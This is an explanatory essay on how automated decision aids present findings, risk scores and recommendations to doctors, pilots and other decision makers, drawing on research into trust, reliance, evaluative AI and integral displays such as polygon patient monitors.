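# How automated outputs are presented to the people who decide

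## What a decision aid shows and what its user must do with it

A decision aid is an automated system that gives information or advice to the person who makes a decision. Doctors use such aids to estimate a patient's risk, courts use them to help decide whom to detain before trial, and recruiters use them to shortlist applicants. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems back to the 1970s, when the early ones relied heavily on intricate decision trees. Developers mostly train newer systems on data instead of writing the rules by hand.

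A system is a decision aid when a person takes the last step. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes a process in which data go into an algorithm, the algorithm produces a recommendation, and a person responds to it. That response is the decision. Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, distinguishes decision aids from two other kinds of tool. A map or a reference book helps a person decide, but no algorithm does part of the work. A fast trading program leaves its supervisor no time to shape a trade. Decision aids fall between these two, because the algorithm does a substantial share of the work but the person still makes the choice.

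The person who makes the final decision can still be influenced by the aid. *Decision-aid or Controller?* gives conditions under which a designer who knows how someone responds to recommendations could completely control that person's decisions through recommendations alone. So what the user sees before deciding matters a good deal, and designers can present the same findings in quite different ways.

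### One patient, three screens

In an invented case, a hospital uses a decision aid that checks patients' records for signs of infection. The aid finds a fever, a high white-cell count and a fast pulse in one patient's record. The doctor on duty must decide whether to start antibiotics now or wait for more tests.

Screen A is a non-integrative display, which means it lists only the three findings, and the user must combine them into a judgment.

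Screen B shows a 40% risk of infection and, next to it, how much each finding contributed to that figure. This is an integrative display, which shows a combined result with the parts it came from, so that the user can inspect those parts.

Screen C shows 40% and nothing else. This is a non-decomposable display, meaning that the user cannot trace the result back to separate contributions.

The three names are working labels based on what the user can see, not on how the program works, so screens B and C could run on the same program. Karlan gives several reasons why a user may get an output without reasons: many algorithms deliver only a recommendation, even the engineers who build models with billions of parameters often cannot understand them, and companies keep some fairly simple algorithms secret to protect their property. The doctor using screen C has the same problem in each case, but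 the remedies differ. A hospital can ask a vendor to reveal parts of an algorithm it has withheld, but a very large model may have no distinct parts to reveal.

*Data in context* (2021), which deals with human reasoning in factories, uses an older, related distinction between formal integration, where an algorithm combines cues by specified rules, and informal integration, where a person combines them by impression. Screen A leaves the doctor to integrate informally, while B and C both use formal integration. The distinction identifies who or what combines the cues, but not whether the user can see how the result was reached. *Data in context* cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms were on average 10% more accurate than people. It adds that the algorithm needs suitable data and that there are things only the person on the spot can perceive, which applies equally to a hospital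 ward.

### What the doctor has to do

Suppose the patient takes steroid tablets, which can raise the white-cell count without any infection. The doctor knows about the tablets because the patient told her, but the aid has no record of them. She has to understand the output, combine it with what she knows, and judge whether to follow it. Interpretive effort is all of this work, including any checking, and each screen distributes it differently.

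Screen A is the easiest for a doctor to understand, because she learned to read temperatures and blood counts in training. To understand the figure of 40%, she has to know which infections it covers, over what period, and whether roughly 40 in every 100 patients with that figure turn out to be infected. Even then she may not know what to do with it. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which a system makes a correct inference that adds nothing to what the person can do, because it gives no rationale she can understand and suggests no actions that would help tell the options apart.

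*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on support for time-critical medical events, distinguishes the "observed space", which is information from the event itself, from the "prediction space", which is information from the system. The doctor has to combine the two, and this is where the tablets matter. With screen A she can give the white-cell count less weight, but she must also weigh everything else in her head. With screen B she can see how much of the 40% came from the white-cell count and treat that part with suspicion. With screen C she can't tell whether the aid used the white-cell count, so if she lowers the figure because of the tablets, she may be correcting for an effect the figure doesn't include.

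This is the usual argument for showing people findings instead of conclusions. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) makes the general case that a recommended action may not be enough for people to make good decisions that reflect their private information and preferences, so an algorithm should highlight the details most relevant to the decision. But the person in the paper's model sees only the features the algorithm highlights, which exposes a weakness of screen A. A list of three findings looks like plain fact, but a person or program chose those three and left out the rest of the chart.

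The user must separately judge whether to follow the output. Karlan points out that a reader who doubts a book's conclusion can go through the argument and weigh the reasons, but that a deep learning system allows no such independent check. In his example, a hiring manager asks a human assistant how the shortlist was chosen, learns that the assistant wanted the "right kind of people", and throws the list out. When she has the same doubt about commercial filtering software, she can't query it, and the company calls its workings a business secret. Pressed for time, she uses the list anyway. In a doctoral thesis, Zhang (2025) makes the related complaint that people often can't work effectively with closed, end-to-end recommendations they had no part in producing, particularly when the recommendations are wrong.

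Screen A contains no overall advice, so the doctor only has to judge whether the findings are sound, for example whether the thermometer was working. Screen C takes her a second to read but more work to check, because she has to return to the chart and assemble something like screen A herself.

According to *Information Displays and Decision Processes* (1993), decision makers balance accuracy against saving effort, and changing the display changes how accurate and how laborious each strategy seems. A display can therefore change how someone decides even if the available information stays the same. A doctor with many patients and a screen full of separate findings might well look only at the fever, so showing her more findings doesn't guarantee that she will inspect them.

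### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, defines trust as the attitude that a system will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and this is the standard definition in the field. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output. People often rely more on systems they trust more, but not always. A doctor who distrusts the infection aid may follow it because the ward is full and she has no time to question it. Another may trust it and still override it because she knows about the steroid tablets.

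Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and they measure reliance by recording what people do. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) gave participants one of three forms of AI support and asked them eight questions about trust. Overall trust scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .187). That result doesn't establish that trust was equal, and finding out whether one group followed bad advice more often than another requires looking at their decisions.

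Lee and See were mainly concerned with calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) summarises later studies of miscalibrated trust, in which some people abandon algorithms after seeing them err and others rely too heavily on algorithmic advice compared with human judgment. The paper also identifies a gap in this literature, which mostly explains how trust forms and affects reliance, and offers less on whether a specific recommendation deserves to be followed. The doctor has to judge a specific recommendation, and the aid may be excellent on average and still mislead her about a patient on steroids.

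### Four things that can happen to advice

If advice is either right or wrong, and the user either follows or overrides it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user follows it** | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| **The user overrides it** | Detrimental overriding | Corrective overriding |

Appropriate reliance means following an output when it is right (correct adherence) and overriding it when it is wrong (corrective overriding). Overreliance means following an output that is wrong (detrimental adherence). One suspected cause is automation bias, a tendency to give automated outputs more weight than they merit. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* notes that medical staff who cannot accurately assess the quality of an output may ignore correct advice or follow incorrect advice.

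How often people follow an aid is a very poor measure of how often they decide correctly. For example, two doctors might each follow an aid's advice for 82 of 100 patients, where the advice is either to treat or to wait and is right for 80 of them. If the first doctor follows 70 right recommendations and 12 wrong ones, she makes 78 correct decisions, because she also overrides the other 8 wrong recommendations. If the second follows 62 right recommendations and all 20 wrong ones, he makes 62 correct decisions.

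Notice that the better doctor still did worse than the aid would have done alone. In general, let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *f* the share of right advice that the user follows, and *o* the share of wrong advice that the user overrides. With only two possible answers, overriding wrong advice always gives the correct one, and so

accuracy = *a f* + (1 − *a*) *o*.

The user is more accurate than the aid only when (1 − *a*) *o* is larger than *a* (1 − *f*), meaning that corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones. If the aid is right 80% of the time, the doctor must override wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which she overrides right advice. This demanding standard gets harder to meet as aids improve.

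*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) follows similar reasoning to the awkward conclusion that an aid may do the most good by making decisions automatically, with no human discretion. Designers could instead present partial analyses and relevant information without recommending a solution, but the paper argues that the same calculation applies to any analysis the user regards as fallible. This seems right, since a doctor using screen A still has to decide whether to believe each finding. The conclusion about automation, however, assumes that users can't tell good advice from bad well enough to pass the test above, and a better display might change that. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) considers whether breaking a business forecast into components, much as screen B does, can reduce people's harmful adjustments while encouraging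 beneficial ones.

In the infection case, a risk of 40% isn't right or wrong about a single patient in the way that "treat" or "wait" is. To fill in the table's four cells, the hospital needs a rule that turns the risk into advice, such as treating every patient above 30%. Screen A gives no overall advice to follow or override, so comparing all three screens fairly requires judging the quality of the doctors' final decisions.

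### Format and stage are different questions

The best-known way of classifying automation is by how much of the job the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the job into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. In the hospital, these would be collecting the temperature and laboratory results, estimating the risk of infection, choosing antibiotics, and sending the order to the pharmacy. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

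Screen A mostly reflects automated acquisition. Screens B and C add automated analysis, because a program combines several readings into one value, which is work the doctor used to do. Moving from B to C changes the format but not the stage of automation, because it hides the individual readings without automating any more of her work.

Conversely, if the hospital replaced the bare 40% with a bare "start antibiotics", the aid would move from analysis to decision selection, but the display would still be non-decomposable. It could also show "start antibiotics" with the contribution of each finding. An experiment that compares screen A with a bare treatment recommendation changes both the aid's function and its format, so its result can't be attributed to format alone.

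The stage of a decision at which a system is used matters in its own right. Wood and colleagues, writing about military systems, ask whether a system's role is advisory, recommendatory or executory. They worry more about software that nominates targets than about software that processes intelligence, although they accept that both can make the same mistakes. They fear that people may hand over the decision about who might live or die, and showing the reasons for a nomination wouldn't by itself remove that concern.

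People often raise the two issues together. One intensive-care doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) said, "I'm really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system", and would rather see the data and then decide. This combines a complaint about stage with a request about format. Screen C would satisfy the complaint because it recommends no action, but it would give the doctor no data.

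## Non-integrative displays, where the user combines the findings

Screen A shows the doctor that a patient has a fever, a high white-cell count and a fast pulse, and she has to combine these findings into a judgment about infection. Writing this out as a calculation is the easiest way to see what it involves, though few doctors would do so in practice, because the calculation must include everything she would otherwise decide in her head.

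### From three findings to one judgment

She starts by reading each finding and asking whether it is sound. The nurse may have taken the temperature just after the patient drank hot tea, or the laboratory may have mixed up two blood samples.

Then she has to decide how much each finding matters. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the proportion of infected patients who have the finding divided by the proportion of uninfected patients who have it. If 60% of infected patients on the ward have a fever like this one and 15% of the others do, the ratio is 4. A ratio above 1 is evidence for infection, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

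Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines these ratios by multiplication:

odds after the findings = odds before the findings × ratio for the fever × ratio for the white-cell count × ratio for the pulse.

Odds are the chance of infection divided by the chance of no infection. Suppose 10% of comparable patients have an infection, so the odds start at 1 to 9. The fever has a ratio of 4 and the white-cell count a ratio of 3. The pulse is abnormal, but its ratio of 0.5 lowers the odds because it is only slightly fast. Infected patients on this ward mostly have a much faster pulse, while patients who are in pain or frightened often have one in this range. A doctor who counts all three abnormal readings as reasons to treat is therefore wrong about the pulse. Multiplying 4, 3 and 0.5 gives 6, so the odds become 6 to 9, which is the 40% risk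 shown on screens B and C.

The multiplication is valid only if the findings are independent among infected patients and also among uninfected ones. Infected patients with a fever, for example, must be no more likely than other infected patients to have a high white-cell count. Fever and a high count probably don't meet this condition, because inflammation can cause both, and a patient can have inflammation after an operation without infection. So the doctor needs a different ratio for the count, calculated only from patients with a fever.

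In the extreme case, the count adds no information beyond the fever, so that ratio is 1, the odds are 2 to 9 and the risk is 18%. Ignoring the overlap more than doubles the estimated risk, and if the hospital treats everyone above 30%, this patient would get antibiotics as a result. A partial overlap that cut the ratio from 3 to 1.5 would give a risk of 25%.

The risk is also 18% if the steroid tablets would have raised the count even without an infection, because the count is then no evidence of one. Screen A shows neither the ratios nor the overlap, so the doctor has to supply both from training and experience.

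### How well people combine findings

Psychologists have studied whether people or formulas are better at combining findings since Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared informal integration by a person, which he called clinical prediction, with integration by a formula, which he called statistical prediction. In all but one, the formula did roughly as well as the person or better.

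Hillel Einhorn's *Expert measurement and mechanical combination* (1972) is the classic study closest to screen A, because it separated reading the findings from combining them. Three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They rated particular features of the tissue and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived. A statistical formula that combined the same pathologists' ratings of the features did predict survival, so the pathologists had identified useful information but lost it when they combined it themselves.

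The formula doesn't have to be a very good one. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), Robyn Dawes discussed a study in which 80 judges predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from ten pieces of information. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Formulas that imitated the judges' predictions reached 0.50, presumably because a formula applies a judge's policy more consistently than the judge does. A formula that gave all ten items equal weight reached 0.60. Using equal weights still requires someone to know whether each item should raise or lower the prediction, and the pulse in the infection case shows how easy that is to get wrong.

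*Data in context* cites a 10% average advantage for algorithms, which comes from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove et al., 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies. In many of those studies, formulas and people did about equally well. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and people in 6% to 16%. A later meta-analysis of hiring and admissions (Kuncel et al., 2013) found a larger gap. Predictions from formulas had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 when people combined the same sort of information by judgment.

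*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) seriously challenged the view that algorithms predict better than people. It found that people without legal training predicted reoffending about as accurately as a commercial algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets, especially when participants did not learn after each case whether they had been right. Algorithms were also more accurate when both they and the participants had a longer list of risk factors, which weakens the case for trying to improve screen A by adding findings to it.

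The point about feedback fits an argument cited in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) that many experiments exaggerate people's biases because they use one-off written scenarios, and that many biases weaken when people can practise and see results. Miller also cites a study of gastroenterology in which intuition beat step-by-step hypothesis testing, but it compared two ways a doctor can think, so it doesn't show that either would beat a formula. A ward doctor may also get little of the feedback that helps. If she gives antibiotics and the patient recovers, she may never learn whether there was an infection.

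### Reasons to leave the combining to a person

Meehl described the best-known exception to his own findings. A formula gives a high chance that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, so anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. The steroid tablets are a similar exception for this doctor, and because the findings are shown separately, she can see exactly where the tablets matter. Making exceptions helps only if users reserve them for cases like these, because a doctor who finds special circumstances in every second patient is back to judging by impression.

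Another reason to let users combine the findings themselves is that their engagement can fall as they work. In one of Zhang's online experiments, 47 people worked out professions from 50 short biographies, with an AI recommendation for each. As they went on, they spent less time on each biography, agreed with the AI more and followed more of its wrong answers. Splitting the work into ten short sessions did not prevent this. Screen A gives no overall answer, so a tired doctor can't drift into accepting one, although she can still skim the findings.

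Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020), in *What does it mean to provide decision support*, argue that a doctor in a routine consultation is competent and responsible for the result. A system that recommends a diagnosis would therefore repeat work she can do herself and give her the extra job of catching its mistakes. They propose "adjustive" support, in which the system finds the patient data the doctor needs and leaves the interpretation to her.

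Richard and colleagues developed the idea by watching endocrinologists at the public hospitals of Lyon and analysing more than 12,000 logged events from their consultations. In the resulting model, doctors appeared to spend more time looking for data than analysing it. They therefore proposed a system that would learn from past searches which records a doctor is likely to want and fetch them at the start. They limit this proposal to routine cases. They accept guideline systems where medical training is poor, and machine-learned predictions where these clearly outperform all other forms of expertise.

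They also claim, too strongly, that responsibility problems no longer arise if the system only supplies data. The system still selects which data to show. If doctors tend to forget to look up a certain test, a program that learns from their searches will leave it out too. Richard and colleagues make the same objection to machine-learned diagnosis, which can reproduce the bad habits of the doctors who supplied the training data.

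### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Miller proposes a system that does more than fetch data. In what he calls evaluative AI, the user picks a hypothesis and the system shows the evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything. He compares it to a friend who never tells you what to do but asks what you are planning and points out the strengths and weaknesses. When he described this friend at a talk, along with another who always gives the right answer and then defends it, only three of more than 100 people preferred the one with the answers. A preference expressed at a talk is weak evidence of what people would choose at work.

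His example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The program narrows seven possible diagnoses to three by filtering out the unlikely ones. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The screen then lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour). The doctor can look at another diagnosis in the same way, and she makes the final decision.

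Miller thinks this suits how good decision makers already work. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who decided best quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation with reasons gives little help to someone who works this way, because the reasons mostly support the recommendation.

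He acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the format makes people work harder, which they generally dislike. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. A doctor alone on a full ward at night is accountable but may not have time to explore.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built and tested a version. They measured each finding by its weight of evidence, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the user can add the weights. In base 2, the weights in the infection case are +2 for the fever, +1.58 for the white-cell count and −1 for the pulse. Their model also allows the user to multiply any weight by its importance. In their example, a clinician ignores dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion,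 which amounts to multiplying its weight by zero. The doctor could do the same with the white-cell count because of the tablets.

In the experiment, 302 people without special expertise judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about the house. One group also saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw that evidence but not the prediction. The evaluative group saw the evidence for and against all three price bands, also without a prediction.

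| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for every price band |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brier score (error in stated likelihoods, lower is better)** | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| **Agreed with the model when it was wrong** | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| **Disagreed with the model when it was right** | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The evaluative group had the best Brier score and took no longer than the others, at about 18 minutes. The gain in the score was modest, and the model was unusually inaccurate because Le and colleagues chose the houses so that it was right for six and wrong for six. Compared with people who saw a prediction, the evaluative group agreed with wrong predictions about 21 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about 7 points more often. If those rates stayed the same and the model was right more than about three-quarters of the time, the extra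 rejections of right predictions would outnumber the wrong predictions avoided. The rates might well change with a better model, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

Le and colleagues then asked 95 other people to explain their choices in writing. The evaluative group mentioned the evidence more often than the others, and some noticed when two price bands had almost equal support. For one house, however, the evidence was all in favour of a medium price and strongly against a high one. Everyone in the evaluative group chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Hiding the recommendation made no difference here, because anyone could infer it from the evidence.

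The model may have made such cases worse by treating the facts about each house as independent. Construction quality and kitchen quality probably go together, so the model may have counted the same advantage twice. People who added up the weights would have repeated the mistake.

The other evidence from 2024 is less encouraging. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), Kornowicz reports a behavioural experiment in which evaluative AI did not significantly improve decisions. Participants engaged little with the evidence, as Miller had feared, and thought much like people using ordinary AI advice. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes software that produces weights of evidence for features of an image and demonstrates it on skin cancer pictures. The software makes the format easier to build, but that doesn't establish that dermatologists decide better with it.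 For now, the case for evaluative AI rests on a good argument and one favourable experiment with house prices, and Kornowicz's result weakens it.

### Pilots choosing where to land

Zhang's work on aviation involves professionals and a more realistic task. When a flight can't reach its destination, because of a problem such as bad weather or a sick passenger, the pilots must choose another airport. For each candidate, they weigh fuel, runway length, wind, braking conditions and many other factors.

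Zhang first interviewed four professional pilots. They worried less about not understanding how an AI works than about whether it could cope with unusual situations, in which pilots sometimes have to depart from standard procedures. Eight pilots then discussed two prototypes. One ranked the surrounding airports and recommended up to three. The other made no recommendations and instead showed "local hints", which are warnings about possible problems at each airport, such as an approaching storm. The hints stayed on the screen during normal flight, so pilots could keep a backup plan in mind before anything went wrong. The pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also did not want to check it case by case.

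Zhang calls checking a recommendation "backward reasoning" because the pilot starts from a finished answer and tries to work out the reasons for it. In forward reasoning, the pilot works from the information towards a choice. To compare the two, Zhang put 32 professional pilots through three scenarios in a flight simulator. Each pilot had recommendations, local hints, both, or a plain table of airport data with no AI elements.

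In one scenario, Hanover looked like the best airport according to the AI, which did not take into account the heavy traffic there. Pilots with recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than pilots with the plain table. Those with hints, alone or combined with recommendations, were better at avoiding it, but they still chose it more often than the pilots with the table.

The plainest display did best, but the scenario contained a trap for the AI, and people who never see an AI's evaluation can't be misled by it. With about eight pilots for each version, the result is suggestive at most. Surprisingly, recommendations did not lead to faster decisions than hints, because pilots used the time they saved to review the recommendation. In another scenario, pilots decided faster when they had hints during normal flight and then got a recommendation in the emergency, because it confirmed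 a plan they already had.

The pilots said gathering and integrating the information was the hardest part, and choosing was comparatively easy once they had it. They liked even the plain table because it put everything in one place. This matches what Richard and colleagues saw in Lyon. But the pilots also found the amount of data overwhelming and wanted help focusing on what was relevant.

### Support for clinical reasoning

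Medical researchers have made similar proposals. In *From clinical decision support to clinical reasoning support systems*, Van Baalen, Boon and Verhoef (2021) start with how clinicians reach and justify conclusions, then ask which parts of that work a system can support. A practical obstacle, according to *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, is that experts recognise many cases immediately by their pattern but reason slowly through difficult ones, and existing tools may not support both.

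In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied how separate pieces of AI information affect a doctor's thinking. They designed eight kinds of cue for treating sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The cues included unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done, and a recommended plan. On one screen, the doctor selected a treatment plan and saw the predicted risk that the patient would need a second-line drug, and how often doctors had chosen that plan for similar patients.

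Researchers observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams, and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while making decisions about complex cases. Some cues helped physicians resolve a contradiction in the case, for instance, and others led them to consider an alternative. Physicians valued a cue when it addressed the right part of the decision, fitted what they were trying to do at that moment and added to what they already knew. This method is good for finding out how doctors use information in their reasoning, but it can't show whether patients would do better.

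### What the user has to trust

When findings are shown separately, the doctor doesn't have to trust a formula for combining them, but she does have to trust each finding, and some are much easier to check than others. She can retake a temperature, but she can't measure the predicted risk of needing a second-line drug at the bedside. If the screen gives no reasons for that prediction, she is in the same position as with screen C, but for a smaller part of the decision. Weights of evidence fall in between, because she can check that the patient has a fever, but a ratio of 4 comes from data about other patients that she has probably never seen.

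She also has to trust the choice of what to show, and mistakes there are harder to notice. Hanover had no warning about traffic because the system did not evaluate traffic. A missing warning looks the same on the screen whether there is no problem or the system didn't check for one. In Miller's example, the doctor has to trust that none of the four diagnoses the program filtered out was the right one. Designers could add a list of everything the system checked and everything it left out, which would help the user spot gaps but give her more to read.

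## Arranging separate readings so that they can be judged together

A hospital that leaves its doctors to combine the readings themselves can make this easier by redrawing screen A. The program could draw three lines outward from a centre, like spokes, mark temperature, white-cell count and pulse on one line each, and join the marks into a triangle. If it scales the lines so that normal readings all fall at the same distance from the centre, a healthy patient produces a small triangle with equal sides. The doctor can see at a glance when the triangle is lopsided or swollen, although the program has not calculated any risk.

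This triangle is an integral display, a graphic that combines several readings into one visual form. The term is easy to confuse with "integrative display", the label for screen B, but an integral display changes only how the findings look.

### Properties that people see together

The term "integral" comes from the psychologist Wendell Garner, who studied which properties of an object people can attend to separately. Two properties are integral if people perceive them as a whole, and separable if people can attend to one and ignore the other. The height and width of a rectangle are integral, according to work cited in *The Role of Integral Displays in Decision Making* (Goldsmith and Schvaneveldt, 1981). The heights of two bars side by side are separable.

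*Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays* (Coury and Boulette, 1992) describes how Garner distinguished integral from separable properties. Suppose people sort rectangles by width as fast as they can. If height and width are integral, people sort more slowly when height varies at random, and faster when height rises and falls with width, than they would from width alone. Separable properties produce neither effect. People also judge similarity differently for the two kinds of property. If two shapes differ by 3 units on one property and 4 on the other, people treat them as about 5 units apart when the properties are integral (the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²)) and about 7 apart when they are separable (3 + 4).

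An integral display helps people recognise readings that change together, but it makes a single reading harder to pick out.

An emergent feature is a visual cue that arises from how the parts of a display combine and that no part has alone. The equal sides of the healthy patient's triangle are an example, because no single corner can be regular or irregular. Researchers disagree about whether such shapes are integral in Garner's strict sense. Coury and Boulette report that Carswell and Wickens tested a range of graphical forms in 1990 and found emergent features, but not the gain in speed that integral properties should produce.

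A display can have an emergent feature without being a single object. If a program scales a row of bars so that normal readings all reach the same height, their tops form a straight line, and one abnormal reading breaks it. In *Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance*, Sanderson, Flach and colleagues (1989) found that people performed better with a bar graph than with a single-object display when the bars had a strong emergent feature that matched what people needed to judge. They also failed to replicate earlier results in favour of single objects. Turning readings into a polygon is therefore only one way for designers to get the benefit, and may not be the best.

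### Matching the layout to the task

The best-known guidance on layout is the proximity compatibility principle. In *Proximity compatibility principle*, Wickens and Carswell (1995) write that displays serving a common task or mental operation should be close together in perceptual space. Conversely, readings that people must judge individually should stay apart.

Readings can be "close" in more ways than distance on the screen. Andre and Wickens (1989), in *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, list physical likeness, such as nearness or shared colour, likeness of format (two digital readouts are closer than a digit and a bar), and being part of the same object. Their example of the last is the attitude indicator in an aircraft cockpit, which uses a single moving horizon to show both how far the nose is up or down and how far the aircraft is tilted sideways. Pilots need both readings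 to make a level turn.

Andre and Wickens tested the principle with two tasks that used the same gauges. The gauges showed airspeed, bank (sideways tilt) and the setting of the flaps, which are panels that give the wings more lift. For example, the gauges might read 8, 3 and 4, each on a scale of 0 to 10.

One task was to estimate the risk of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The person has to lower the estimate for high airspeed, raise it for bank and lower it for flaps. Bad bank and flap settings also matter more at low airspeed, so the person can't decide how much weight to give them without checking the airspeed. All three readings bear on one answer, so under the principle they should be shown as a group.

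The other task was to recall the reading on one gauge, such as bank. The person has to answer 3 without confusing it with the 8 and the 4 on the other gauges. Under the principle, each gauge should be distinct for this task.

The participants were students with no flight experience, nine in the first experiment and eight in the second. They saw five dials for 1.5 seconds, two of them irrelevant, and learned only afterwards which question to answer. The effects of colour broadly fitted the principle. Giving the three relevant dials different colours significantly slowed the stall estimates. Giving them one shared colour significantly worsened recall of single dials and appeared to improve the stall estimates, though that improvement was not significant by itself.

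In their first experiment, Andre and Wickens found that people estimated stall risk most accurately when the relevant dials were far apart. They concluded that what mattered most was how close the relevant dials were to the irrelevant ones. A designer who moves three vital signs together into a crowded corner of a monitor might therefore make them harder to combine.

### Learning to predict from a shape

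Goldsmith and Schvaneveldt tested whether integral displays help people make better predictions, a task closer to the infection doctor's. In their first experiment, 90 psychology students repeatedly saw two readings, guessed a number that depended on them, and then saw the correct number. Half saw the readings as the width and height of a rectangle, and half saw them as two bars.

Some students had to learn a rule that added the readings. Others had to learn a configural rule, in which the meaning of one reading depends on the other, and a third group had to learn a mixture of the two. Under the configural rule, the answer was 18 when both readings were at their highest or both at their lowest, and 0 when one was at its highest and the other at its lowest. When the readings were drawn as rectangles, the largest and smallest squares meant 18, and the longest, thinnest rectangle meant 0.

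The score was the correlation between a student's guesses and the correct numbers. With the adding rule, the rectangle group averaged about 0.87 over the first 100 trials and the bar group 0.74, but both reached 0.91 over the next 100. With the configural rule, neither group learned much at first, but the rectangle group later scored higher, at 0.41 against 0.23. Goldsmith and Schvaneveldt inferred that an integral display helps most while people are still working out the rule.

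Their second experiment did not support this. Thirty new students had 600 trials with the configural rule, and the bar group did slightly better than the rectangle group throughout, though not significantly. Over the first 200 trials, the new rectangle group scored about the same as the earlier rectangle group, but the new bar group did far better than the earlier bar group on an identical task. With 15 students per group, chance differences between the groups may explain much of either result.

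Goldsmith and Schvaneveldt got their strongest result when they drew three readings as a triangle, much like the one proposed for screen A. After 750 trials over three days with a configural rule, the triangle group reached a correlation of about 0.69 and the bar group about 0.35. But the students saw the same 125 combinations six times each, and Goldsmith and Schvaneveldt ask whether they had learned a rule or had only memorised the answer for each picture. Memorised answers would be little use to a doctor whose patient has a combination of readings she has never seen.

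Later evidence is also mixed. Edgell and Morrissey (1992), in *Separable and unitary stimuli in nonmetric multiple-cue probability learning*, ran two similar learning experiments that also included configural information and reported no differences in how people used it. Goldsmith and Schvaneveldt had already found in pilot tests that people made worse predictions from a cartoon face whose features represented the readings. They suspected that people need to compare the sizes of the readings, which is difficult with a face.

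### When time is short

Coury and Boulette studied process control, where an operator must recognise what state a system is in. They trained 20 people to sort sets of four readings into four system states. Half saw the readings as digits and half as the corners of a polygon. Everyone had to reach 90% accuracy in training before the timed tests.

Under the strictest time limit, the polygon group was right 73% of the time and the digit group 58%. Under the two looser limits the digit group did better, with 90% against 81% and then 88% against 80%. However, Coury and Boulette based each limit on the person's own speed in training, and people read polygons about twice as fast as digits, so the digit group always had more time. Comparing conditions with similar viewing times is more informative:

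| Time to view the display | Digits | Polygon |
|---|---|---|
| **About 1.8 seconds** | 88% correct | 81% correct |
| **About 0.9 seconds** | 58% correct | 80% correct |

When people have little time to look, the polygon's advantage is larger than it appears from the headline figures. With another second to look, people did better with the plain numbers.

The polygon group made most of its wrong classifications in borderline cases. Two of the states differed mainly in which of two readings was below about 50 and which was above. When both readings are close to 50, the two states produce almost the same polygon, but 46 and 54 are still easy to tell apart as digits. Accidents tend to be urgent and ambiguous, so Coury and Boulette recommend showing both the polygon and the digits. This takes up some space on the screen, but it seems the safest conclusion to draw from their results.

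### Patient monitors

Hospital monitors mostly show each vital sign as its own number and trace, and researchers have been trying to replace this layout for decades. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2020) reviews 16 studies that compared new designs with conventional monitors. Twelve found faster detection or response, and ten found better accuracy or treatment, but Andrade and colleagues warn that weak methods undermine some of these results.

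One of the earliest of these studies, *Visual display format affects the ability of anesthesiologists to detect acute physiologic changes* (Gurushanthaiah and colleagues, 1995), tested three display formats from a commercial anaesthesia machine on 13 anaesthesia residents: numbers, sliding markers on separate scales, and a hexagon that was regular when all six readings were at their ideal values. The residents had to report when a reading changed and in which direction. They were faster and more accurate with both graphic formats than with numbers. The separate scales did not join the readings into one shape, so some of the benefit probably came from showing quantities as positions.

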